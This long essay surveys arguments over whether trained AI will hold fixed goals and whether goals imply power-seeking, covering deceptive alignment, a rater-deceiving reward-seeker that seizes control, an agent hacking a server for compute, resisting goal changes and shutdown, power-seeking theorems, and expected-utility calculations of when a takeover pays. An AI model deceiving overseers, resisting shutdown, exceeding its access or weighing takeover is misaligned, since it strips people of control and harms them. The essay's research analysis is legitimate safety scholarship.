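Violet Hour expects future AI to have goals in some sense, and begins by asking why people say that anything has goals. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. Someone then moves the rat back so that the lever is six steps away. If the rat had only learned a series of movements, it would take three steps and paw at the air. Most people would expect it to walk six steps and press the lever, because they think it is trying to get food.

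This way of thinking relies on two properties. *Internal coherence* means that, in a given setting, a system's parts push together towards one end. *Behavioural flexibility* means that the system reaches its end despite obstacles. A cactus is coherent but not very flexible. Its parts all serve its survival, but it keeps growing spines in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. A system that kept changing its aims but pursued each one effectively would be flexible without being very coherent.

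Coherence also depends on the setting. One parasite makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it and let the parasite complete its life cycle. At other times the ant looks for food as usual. Each behaviour serves some goal, but no single goal explains both.

Violet Hour thinks developers are training AI to have both properties. A language model works towards completing the task in its prompt, and developers want it to find another way if some code won't run. This is roughly the planning premise. But this behaviour shows only what the AI is pursuing in one task, just as the experiment shows only what the rat is pursuing in one laboratory.

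Defenders need two more assumptions to conclude that training would produce the AI they fear. The *Preference Assumption*, which is the fixed-goal claim, is that training by default gives an AI preferences about outcomes that stay the same from task to task and concern the world after the current training episode (one practice task) has ended. The *Planning Assumption* is that the AI chooses its actions mainly because it expects them to satisfy those preferences. Violet Hour calls the combination "Consequentialist Planning". An AI could meet one condition without the other. For example, it might have a lasting preference for diamonds but hardly ever act on it, or it might be excellent at planning whatever someone last asked it to do.

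### Two stories that need both assumptions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has told the first story, called *deceptive alignment*, in most detail. An AI begins training with a jumble of rules of thumb. It learns that it is in training, and further training shapes these rules into a consistent goal, probably not the one its developers intended. The AI then behaves well only because this serves its goal, and turns on people once that is safe. The goal has to extend past the end of training, because otherwise the AI would have no reason to wait. It has to persist, because otherwise the AI would have a different goal by the time it could act. It also has to guide the AI's plans, because otherwise the AI would be behaving well for some other reason.

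People give two arguments for expecting a skilled planner to have a fixed goal. One is that training favours simple patterns, and wanting diamonds seems simpler than wanting diamonds only in this task and only until Friday. The other is that almost any long-term goal would lead a clever AI to behave well in training, while only a narrow range of goals matches what humans want.

Violet Hour compares the deceiver with an AI that follows instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly. Both have to understand the current task and what their trainers want. The deceiver also needs a lasting goal, and has to keep checking whether it is time to act on it. It is therefore simpler only if lasting goals are remarkably simple, which someone would have to show. Violet Hour answers the counting argument with a parody from Quintin Pope, another critic. An image generator could secretly draw a llama, erase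 it, and then draw what the user wanted. There are countless llamas it could draw first and only one way of going straight to the picture, but nobody concludes that image generators secretly draw llamas.

The parody is a little unfair, because a hidden llama adds nothing to the finished picture, while a lasting goal could be what makes the deceiver behave well. But Pope is right that counting goals doesn't help until there is a reason to expect a lasting goal.

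In the second story, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company trains an AI called Alex by having people rate its work. The raters have predictable biases, so Alex sometimes scores higher by deceiving them. It learns to do whatever earns reward, and after its release it seizes control to secure more reward.

In training, though, reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the AI, and that number no longer exists after training. To want reward after training, Alex must have come to think of it as something that still exists, such as a figure stored in a particular data centre. An AI that cared only about its score on the current task would do just as well in training and would have no obvious reason to take over later. Violet Hour thinks such an AI would more naturally fall back on old habits, and compares it to people who lose their religion, who don't usually devote themselves to doing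 what God would have wanted if he had existed.

Other routes to disaster don't need a fixed goal. One reader imagined a prompt with a typo that turns one copy of an AI into a paperclip maximizer, which then hacks into other computers and gives the same prompt to more copies. The reader also thought an AI that cared only about its current task might seize whatever it could before the task ended. Violet Hour doesn't deny that other risks exist, and the reader agreed that deceptive alignment, as the essay describes it, requires preferences that outlast the task.

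### An outcome in every task

Every child in a school has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of them all. Violet Hour thinks a similar gap separates the fixed-goal claim from the arguments that Peter Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, give for expecting AI to pursue outcomes. Let P(*e*, *o*) mean that the AI pursues outcome *o* in task *e*. Violet Hour thinks they support, at best,

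∀*e* ∃*o* P(*e*, *o*),

which means that in every task there is some outcome the AI pursues. The fixed-goal claim is

∃*o* ∀*e* P(*e*, *o*),

which means that there is some outcome the AI pursues in every task. The second implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday. The assistant arranges the meeting for a reasonable hour, sets reminders, and finds another route when the trains stop running. The meeting is days after the conversation, so the assistant's preference already extends beyond the current episode. In its next task, the assistant investigates a scientific question and keeps changing its approach until it has an answer. It skilfully pursued an outcome in each task, but it didn't interrupt the science to check on the meeting, so there may be no single outcome it pursued in both.

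### By what criterion?

Yudkowsky responds to examples like this by asking what criterion the AI uses to select its plans. He didn't fully argue for the fixed-goal claim in the 2021 conversations, so Violet Hour pieced together an argument from his remarks. In this reconstruction, if an AI reliably produces helpful plans, something in it must be picking them out from the unhelpful ones in every task. If the plans are useful in the world, whatever picks them out must be sensitive to what happens after the task is over. Effective thinking consists of searching for possible results and scoring them, so an AI that does this consistently will look approximately like something with a utility function. On this view, developers who believe they are teaching obedience are shaping a utility function, and small mistakes in it could be fatal.

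Violet Hour accepts that there is a lasting criterion and that it takes consequences into account. But the criterion could be to carry out the current request within certain standards. A taxi driver, for example, follows one rule all day, to take passengers where they ask to go, without having a destination of their own. Following this rule requires some foresight about traffic. The driver would have a fixed goal if they wanted the world to contain as many delivered passengers as possible, and they might then see a reason to force people into the taxi. Skill at avoiding traffic doesn't show which kind of driver someone is. Neither does the existence of a utility function that fits the driver's behaviour, since one also fits the behaviour of Shah's twitching robot.

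One reader asked whether harmlessness is itself a fixed goal, since a truly harmless AI cares in every task about whether it is causing harm. Violet Hour replied by sketching how such an AI might work when a child asks for help with faulty code. The request triggers one habit of thinking of errors to check for and another of thinking of encouraging words, and the AI chooses among the resulting options. Harmlessness shapes those options, but the AI never needs to picture a world in which it has done no harm and steer towards it. The reader saw no important difference between discarding harmful options and never thinking of them, since either way the AI disfavours harm, and whether harm occurs is a fact about the future.

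The line between following a rule and pursuing a goal is thin, but some cases are clear. Someone who wants to minimize the number of lies they ever tell would tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, while someone who refuses to lie would not.

### Staying on course

The best argument on the other side is Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, which doesn't mention utility functions. In 2023, AI was poor at long projects, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact, because both depended on whether a system returns to its target after a setback.

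Byrnes argued in his review of the post that the same limitation of language models can reassure one person and disappoint an investor. The models don't try hard to complete long projects on their own, so AI can't yet found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos. If engineers fix that limitation, they also remove the reason to feel reassured.

Soares gives a strong reason to expect an AI to keep its target during a task, but less reason to expect it to keep the target afterwards. That gap matters less as tasks get longer. If the task is to run a company for ten years, an AI that keeps its target throughout has a goal that lasts ten years. Violet Hour agrees that sufficiently long training episodes increase the risk of catastrophe.

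Barnett and Gillen have tasks of this size in mind, such as curing cancer or repeating the Manhattan Project. Nobody can tell an AI which steps to take, because nobody knows them, so people have to specify the task by its result. The obstacles are also too varied for the AI to memorize a solution to each. It needs some stored description of the result, and a way to work out, when it meets an obstacle, what would still lead there. Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if

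P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*),

where *G* is success, *S* is the state of the world afterwards, and *A* is what the AI did. In other words, once you know how things turned out, learning how the AI brought them about tells you nothing more about whether it succeeded. To find out whether a treatment removed a patient's cancer and left the patient otherwise unharmed, you examine the patient.

Barnett and Gillen don't claim that the AI would pursue such goals perfectly or by any means necessary. People often give up on their goals, yet they have still reshaped the planet. An AI might also have constraints, such as always acting kindly, but Barnett and Gillen worry that simple constraints are easy to get around. For example, an AI that never states a falsehood can still mislead people by leaving things out. A better rule would be not to leave people with less accurate beliefs, but that is again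 a rule about outcomes.

None of this implies that the AI will have the same goal in its next project, and Barnett and Gillen admit that there is "initially little reason" for a trained AI to have completely stable goals. They describe an AI that reads a description of a puzzle and takes solving it as its final goal, so its goal changes with every task. They think this makes things worse, because in the middle of a longer job the AI might come across text that resembles a puzzle description and change its goal when nobody meant it to. They think an AI whose goals kept shifting would most likely just break, but if it went on working competently, it could end up pursuing something nobody wanted.

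So Barnett and Gillen don't need to show that an AI's goal is fixed, only that it has an unintended goal that lasts long enough to do damage. But an AI whose goals change unpredictably is different from the patient deceiver Hubinger describes, and developers would look for it in different ways.

Violet Hour finds that one argument in their report comes closer to supporting the fixed-goal claim. The argument is that an AI trained on ambitious tasks will probably retain some ambitious motives. Violet Hour replies that training on a broad range of tasks makes this less likely, because a goal that is active in every task has a huge number of chances to interfere with one and lower the AI's score. An AI that hid its goal well would avoid this pressure, but the goal would first have to survive training until the AI was clever enough to hide it.

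### How far does planning spread?

Gillen returned to the subject with Matt MacDermott in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, which considers an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project. At some point the AI could use more computing power, which it could get by breaking into a server. MacDermott thought the AI might never look for such a plan, even if it knew how to hack. An AI could choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating old ones, and in the same way it could plan experiments without planning to break into servers.

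Gillen replied that research is largely noticing that you lack something and finding a way to get it. He argued that an AI that has practised this in thousands of situations will probably do it here too. He also claimed that in any genuinely novel project of this length, he could find more than ten parts less like the AI's training than the burglary is.

MacDermott had no refutation but doubted that the habit would spread so evenly. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, so what an AI can use may depend on accidents of how it learned. MacDermott also expected that training could give an AI a distinctive research style that made it overlook some effective strategies. Gillen thought a capable researcher would notice the gap and work to correct it, unless the style was part of its goal.

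Gillen made the stronger argument in this exchange, at least for very capable AI, since developers want an AI that notices its own gaps. But an AI that breaks into a server to finish its project is using an alarming method to reach the goal someone gave it, and it may have no goal of its own when the project is over.

### Would a temporary goal make itself permanent?

An AI that takes on a temporary goal from a user might resist giving it up. An assistant determined to get its user to Thursday's meeting is less likely to succeed if someone gives it a different goal on Wednesday, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If Bostrom's point about keeping one's present goals applies here, temporary goals could become permanent even if training didn't make them so.

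Violet Hour separates two claims about an agent that prefers some outcome. The weak claim is that trying to preserve this preference would make the outcome more likely. The strong claim is that trying to preserve it is best in light of everything the agent values. People who like money have a weak reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but most of them wouldn't, because they care about other things. A sprinter can badly want a gold medal and still not poison the other runners, even if nobody would find out.

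The usual arguments support only the weak claim, but concluding that an AI would act to protect its goal requires the strong one. If the assistant cares about the meeting because the user asked it to, resisting the user's next instruction would defeat the purpose. The strong claim is plausible for an agent that ultimately cares only about outcomes, but the argument was meant to settle whether training produces such agents.

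One defender illustrated the worry with an AI that uses one utility function in some situations and a second in others. While using the first, the AI has a reason to rewrite its own code so that it always uses the first. This is a real problem for anyone who designs an AI that way, because at each moment the AI acts only to maximize the current function. The taxi driver doesn't have this problem, because the driver has no wish to make the previous passenger's destination permanent.

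Grace and Shah discussed a gentler process by which a system's goals might become more fixed. Grace said that a system *weakly* has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. An agent that acts erratically because its urges conflict and come and go has a reason to reform itself, and is liable to become one that works steadily towards some of the things it had urges for. Grace pictured this as a force that pulls things towards being more goal-directed. It probably doesn't act on things with no goals, and it is unclear how strong it is elsewhere.

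Shah basically agreed. His own criticism of coherence arguments had concerned an earlier step, the inference from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He also doubted that coherence had much to do with takeover. He worried about a particular kind of thinking, in which an AI considers many plans, predicts their consequences, rates them by some simple measure, and carries out the highest-rated one. An AI that predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people would be very useful without thinking in this way.

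Grace's force works by removing conflicts, and an AI can have different goals in different tasks without any conflict. If two users wanted the same meeting room at the same time, the assistant's jobs would conflict, and it would need some way to choose. But it could follow a rule like "first come, first served" without having a goal of its own. The force would have more conflicts to remove in an AI that already had several preferences of its own about the world. But as a reader of the exchange observed, humans mostly settle for a mixture of goals and maximize none of them.

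### Caring about how things happen

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, draws a different distinction, between preferences that concern only the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after, and preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a preference of the second kind, and may apply all their intelligence to it instead of looking for loopholes. Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about future states, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished, but he thinks it could also have the other kind.

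Byrnes answers three arguments that an AI skilled at planning would care *only* about future states. The first is that AIs of this kind would outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI as able as a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could stop all rivals from appearing, even if, like von Neumann, it cared about other things too. The second is that preferences about future states would override the AI's other preferences when it reflected on itself. Byrnes is somewhat unsure about this but has seen no compelling version of the argument. An AI optimizes what it wants to optimize, by methods it wants to use, though people sometimes talk as if the pressure came from outside. The third is that training selects for AI that cares only about its score. Byrnes finds this argument scary for the usual kinds of reward, and in his own research he looks for other kinds that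 might produce something like human compassion.

Byrnes originally attributed the extreme view to Yudkowsky, and added a caveat after a reader objected that Yudkowsky had never stated it. Another reader, closer to Yudkowsky, made the more awkward point that someone has to write down how an AI would trade off mixed preferences, not just say that it could have them, and the result might be so complex that training is unlikely to produce it.

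Byrnes is still very pessimistic, because of where he thinks future AI will get its skill. He uses made-up figures to put the chance that a language model proves a difficult theorem at 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to imitate human text, and 30% after all the reinforcement learning that follows. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which training raises the chance, and Byrnes thinks it brings human decency along with human skill. He expects later AI to learn entirely from reward and to treat people as things to use. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines leaving AIs in a closed box until they have made as much intellectual progress as human civilization makes in centuries. The influence of human text would fade and selection by results would take over, so the AIs would have to be ruthless at the start or become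 ruthless along the way.

This is a serious argument for something like the fixed-goal claim, but it adds a premise about training to the one about planning. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes thinks an unstated assumption about "Approval Reward" divides the two camps. Approval Reward is roughly the satisfaction people get from others' approval. Nearly everyone has it and finds it hard to imagine a mind without it, while many pessimists take for granted that advanced AI will lack it.

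Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes extremely hard, but says that people don't need to build such an AI, especially at the intermediate levels of ability where AI could help with safety research. If he is right, a useful AI can be skilled at planning without having a fixed goal. Byrnes could answer that training may produce long-term goals whether or not anyone needs them.

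Defenders would have to explain what kind of feedback turns "do what this user asks" into "bring about this state of the world", and why the new goal would persist despite all the tasks it interferes with. Violet Hour had already asked for a theory of this kind in *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of a paper by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued that AI will acquire goals of broader scope as it becomes more capable. One of their examples was InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. But InstructGPT extended its obedience to another language without acquiring the goal of bringing about any particular outcome. Their other example was that humans evolved to want the approval of the people around them, and some now want the approval of millions or of later generations.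 Violet Hour found this suggestive, but it is a single case, and nobody knows exactly why it happened.

Critics have mostly described how a good instruction-follower would behave. Violet Hour sketches its inner workings, but the sketch is openly speculative and leaves unclear what the AI would do when a request conflicts with the AI's own standards in a situation nobody foresaw. The sketch best fits an AI that learned mainly from human text and short tasks. If developers increasingly reward AI for results in projects that last months, critics will have to explain why it would still care about what the user asked for, and not just about the results.

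## Does having a goal imply seizing resources without limit?

Suppose training does give an AI a goal that lasts from task to task. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence. Defenders of the restated argument infer that the AI would keep acquiring these resources until humans had no control left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides this inference into three claims.

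- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

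Bostrom's original statement of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit within a single sentence, which Thorstad thinks is too quick. He too uses the example of robbing a bank, which he wouldn't do even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to justify. Nearly everyone wants a salary, few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

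An AI may have none of these scruples, but the fact that power is useful doesn't show that the AI lacks them.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points to more ordinary drawbacks of seeking resources. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Gallow complains that people often say an AI "will be incentivised" to get something and then conclude that it will try. The phrase can mean that the thing would be useful to have, or that it would be rational to pursue it. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, though strictly it is an equivocation.

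Some people have answered Gallow that a superintelligent AI would face much smaller downsides than a person does when acquiring resources. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the downsides small without assuming something about the AI's desires. This is true of downsides such as lost time or a guilty conscience, but the chance of failure falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever the agent wants. Defenders have a stronger argument when they rely on that lower chance of failure.

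### How misaligned would the AI have to be?

The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned AI (AI with goals that people consider undesirable) and that misaligned AI will seek power over humans. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone.

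He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. In *rapid swamping*, the AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

Researchers have documented many smaller failures. One simulated agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such failures to continue and some to go unnoticed. He doubts that they will grow into catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping, because many come from very simple systems that didn't understand what their task was for.

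He illustrated the difference with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model he considered far from the best, whether it would do this. The reply was that it would not, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

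This is good evidence against stories in which an AI causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable AI would do with a real opportunity to take control because, as readers replied to Müller and Cannon, an agent can understand ethics well without being moved by it.

### Counting reward functions

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. Alexander Turner and four colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, moves to a state and collects the reward attached to it. A reward *t* steps in the future counts for γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The agent follows a plan that maximizes its total discounted reward.

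Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, leaves only what the agent could collect afterwards. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is, on average, to get whatever it turns out to want.

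To see how the proof works, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room and settle in one of two other states. It is so patient that only the final state matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so entering the room is better in the other four. If the room led to 99 states instead of two, entering it would be better in 99% of the possible assignments.

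The general theorem concerns two choices that lead to separate parts of the world. If the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and in those models most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

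Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about keeping options open, which is much less than disempowering humanity. An agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to get what it wants, even if it wants to save the whales.

He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this is a real prediction about AI, developers have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it isn't, presumably because a sensible agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that AI would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

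Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the values he places on these four acts would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he is likely to commit one, or that he was lucky to turn out as he did.

The Dreamland objection is the most damaging because it shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. The old lady example is less decisive. Thorstad's upbringing made him very unlikely to want to rob her, but the two sides disagree about whether AI training is comparably reliable.

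Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model in 2023. They assumed that an AI learns some reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation it met during training, and that all such functions are equally likely. They then constructed a new situation in which most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes already knows not to steal an unattended albino snake. Modern AI systems also apply what they learn to new cases, although imperfectly, so the reward functions aren't equally likely. He is right about that, but a garden snake resembles an albino snake far more closely than anything in training resembles a real chance to take control of the world, so it is hard to know how reassuring the comparison is.

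### What random goals predict

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent AI could have almost any goal. Gallow asks what we could predict about such an AI if its desires were random. He imagines an agent, Sia, that maximizes expected utility. Each way the world could go gets a score for how well it satisfies Sia's desires, and Gallow draws each score independently from distributions symmetric around the same average.

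If Sia has to make a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one act is to keep calculating digits of π and the other is to stop and use humanity's atoms for something else.

Sia becomes more predictable when it has more than two options or makes a series of choices. Gallow finds that it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that lead to further choices, and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia is offered a prize each day, and taking one ends the game. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones, so it will probably wait.

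A bias of this kind can be very weak. Gallow says that if you asked him for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably wouldn't choose either. The biases also may not favour taking over the world. Killing everyone might leave Sia with fewer choices to make, since other agents force it to make decisions. A bias towards more choices can even favour risking death. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives, it is likely to play.

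Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the exact probability hardly matters when deciding whether to worry about catastrophe, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't show that people should expect catastrophe by default, which is the claim Gallow set out to test.

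Gallow's model has a more serious weakness. He draws every score independently, so learning that Sia gives a high score to a world with 1,001 paperclips tells us nothing about her score for a world with 1,002. Real goals are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips wants them in a huge range of circumstances, and steel helps it make them in nearly all of those circumstances. Gallow shows that power-seeking doesn't follow from random desires, but an AI with an ordinary, orderly goal might still seek power.

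Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that both proponents and critics pay more attention to the goals future AI is likely to have. Human intentions and training methods will probably constrain those goals, and if power isn't useful for the goals that result, it doesn't matter that it would be useful for most others. They cite Gallow's use of random desires as an example of a critic's argument that needs this attention.

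### When power is almost absolute

Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does. Like Gallow, he considers an expected-utility maximizer with a randomly generated utility function, but he makes fewer assumptions about how the utilities of different outcomes are related. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

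Real options are rarely so neatly related, because most choices rule something out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what such agents would tend to choose in every case. For example, an agent might have two options and ten possible outcomes. Option A lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

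An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0. Option A is worth 1 to this agent, because it can rule out the one bad outcome, while option B is worth only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please gives a single outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Option A is worth 1/9 to this agent, and option B 1/4. So the kind of power an agent wants depends on its goals, and someone who doesn't know those goals can't say which option it will take.

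This difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would rank any other position higher, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less about AI in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power, and where pursuing power is risky and usually rules out a quiet private life.

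This weakens the critics' examples, because bank robbers and would-be billionaires don't have a good chance of gaining absolute power, and defenders are worried about an AI that does. But Tarsney adds that near-absolute power will tempt most maximizers, with an important exception for those that can already expect something very good without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends will accept any pizza topping that anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

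### A takeover with a satiable goal

How good the alternative has to be depends on the goal. A *satiable* goal is one that an agent can achieve more or less completely with limited resources. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. An *unsatiable* goal is one that an agent can always achieve to a greater degree with more resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

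Take an AI with the satiable goal of curing a particular disease. If it cooperates with people, it has a 0.90 chance of finding the cure. It could instead try to take over the world, with probability *p* of success. If the takeover succeeds, the cure is practically guaranteed, but human welfare is ruined. If it fails, people shut the AI down and the disease remains uncured. Let *g* be the weight the AI gives to the cure and *h* the weight it gives to human welfare. The expected utilities are

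cooperation: 0.90*g* + *h*

takeover: *pg* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Suppose first that the takeover has a 0.8 chance of success. Even an AI that is completely indifferent to people (*h* = 0) would decline, because a takeover is a worse way to cure the disease, worth only 0.80*g* compared with 0.90*g* for cooperating.

With a 0.99 chance of success, the takeover is worth 0.99*g* + 0.01*h*. This is better than cooperating if 0.09*g* is greater than 0.99*h*, which means the AI gives human welfare less than about 0.09 of the weight it gives the cure. An AI that gave human welfare a tenth of the cure's weight would still cooperate.

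A takeover can at most make the cure certain, so it can add at most 0.10*g*. This limits Bostrom's argument about satiable goals. He pointed out that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it always has some use for more resources, if only to recount the paperclips. But the extra certainty is worth very little, and a small amount of concern for people would outweigh it.

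A satiable goal therefore leads to takeover only if takeover is more reliable than cooperation and the AI gives human welfare very little weight, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Defenders of the restated argument think both conditions are likely. They expect a very capable AI to be almost certain to win, and they think developers who can't reliably set an AI's goals can't ensure that it gives people any weight. Neither claim follows from the AI having a goal.

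### A takeover with an unsatiable goal

Now suppose the AI wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and the value it gets grows linearly with its resources. If it cooperates, people let it use a thousandth of the resources it could have by taking over. Call the value of that thousandth one unit. Cooperation still works with probability 0.90, so its expected value is 0.9 units. A takeover with a 0.8 chance of success has an expected value of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 units.

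The AI that wanted to cure a disease declined these odds even when it was indifferent to people, but the AI that wants digits of π accepts them unless it values human welfare at more than about 999 units, roughly a thousand times everything it could gain by cooperating. If it is indifferent to people, it will attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is above 0.09%. People could change this calculation by offering it a larger share, but whether any share would satisfy it is a question about bargaining.

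This is rapid swamping, in which the AI might care about people a great deal and still take over because it could gain so much. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a general result of this kind in 2015. Their agent adds up value across the regions of a universe and can move resources between them. Suppose the best and worst states of one region differ in value to the agent by at most *c*. If the agent can gain more than *c* elsewhere by stripping that region of resources, its best strategy won't leave the region alone. If its goal is insatiable and enough resources are available, the gain will eventually exceed any fixed *c*.

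Thorstad replies that nothing in the model makes *c* small or gives the human region a low weight. If the agent cared more about that region than about others, it would move resources there. He suggests that developers could also put an upper limit on the AI's utility, make the AI risk-averse, or give it moral constraints. These measures might work, and an upper limit would make an unsatiable goal satiable. But developers would need to be able to choose such features of an AI's goals, and according to the restated argument, they don't know how to do this reliably.

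The goal doesn't have to be exactly linear. Suppose the first unit of resources is worth 1 and every tenfold increase adds only 1 more. All the resources in the example are then worth 4, so a takeover with a 0.8 chance of success is worth 3.2, while cooperating is worth 0.9. The AI would still take over unless it valued human welfare almost three times as much as that first unit. This threshold is far lower than 999, but many possible AIs would not meet it.

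A defender can also argue that one unsatiated goal among many may be enough to make an AI favor a takeover. Suppose an AI's goals are mostly satiable. These have a combined weight of 1, and the AI achieves them with probability 0.90 by cooperating or 0.80 by attempting a takeover. It also has a faint wish for more digits of π, worth 0.01 per unit of resources. If successful, cooperation brings one unit and a takeover brings a thousand, so cooperating is worth 0.90 + 0.009 = 0.909 and attempting a takeover is worth 0.80 + 8 = 8.8. The takeover is worth more because of the wish for digits, the only goal that a thousand times more resources can do much for. To hold the AI back, human welfare would need almost ten times the weight of all its satiable goals together.

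This is the best reply to the bank-robbery example, since an AI with many decent motives could still be dangerous. But the reply assumes the AI would trade one value for another at a fixed rate, however much it already had of either. Many people would always like a little more money, but they don't conclude that a large enough sum would justify anything. An AI could likewise rule out some acts entirely, or care less and less about π as its other values came under threat. However, nobody has shown that training would reliably produce an AI like that.

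In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad names two premises that would make an AI likely to resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to catastrophe. Either the AI places no value on human welfare and preferences for their own sake, or its other goals can often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. The same premises would make it likely to seize resources without limit, but each requires a further assumption. The first leads to this result only if takeover serves the AI's goals better than cooperation, as the cure example shows. The second requires something like an insatiable goal that the AI trades against human welfare at a constant rate, and adding this assumption most fully restores the strong prediction.

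The claim that having a goal implies seizing resources without limit also depends on the AI being a particular kind of expected-utility maximizer. An AI that plans superbly but dislikes risk would not gamble everything on a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if it wanted to calculate π forever. It would wait for better odds, so an AI with an insatiable goal might cooperate for a long time, though that may not help people much if the odds keep improving.

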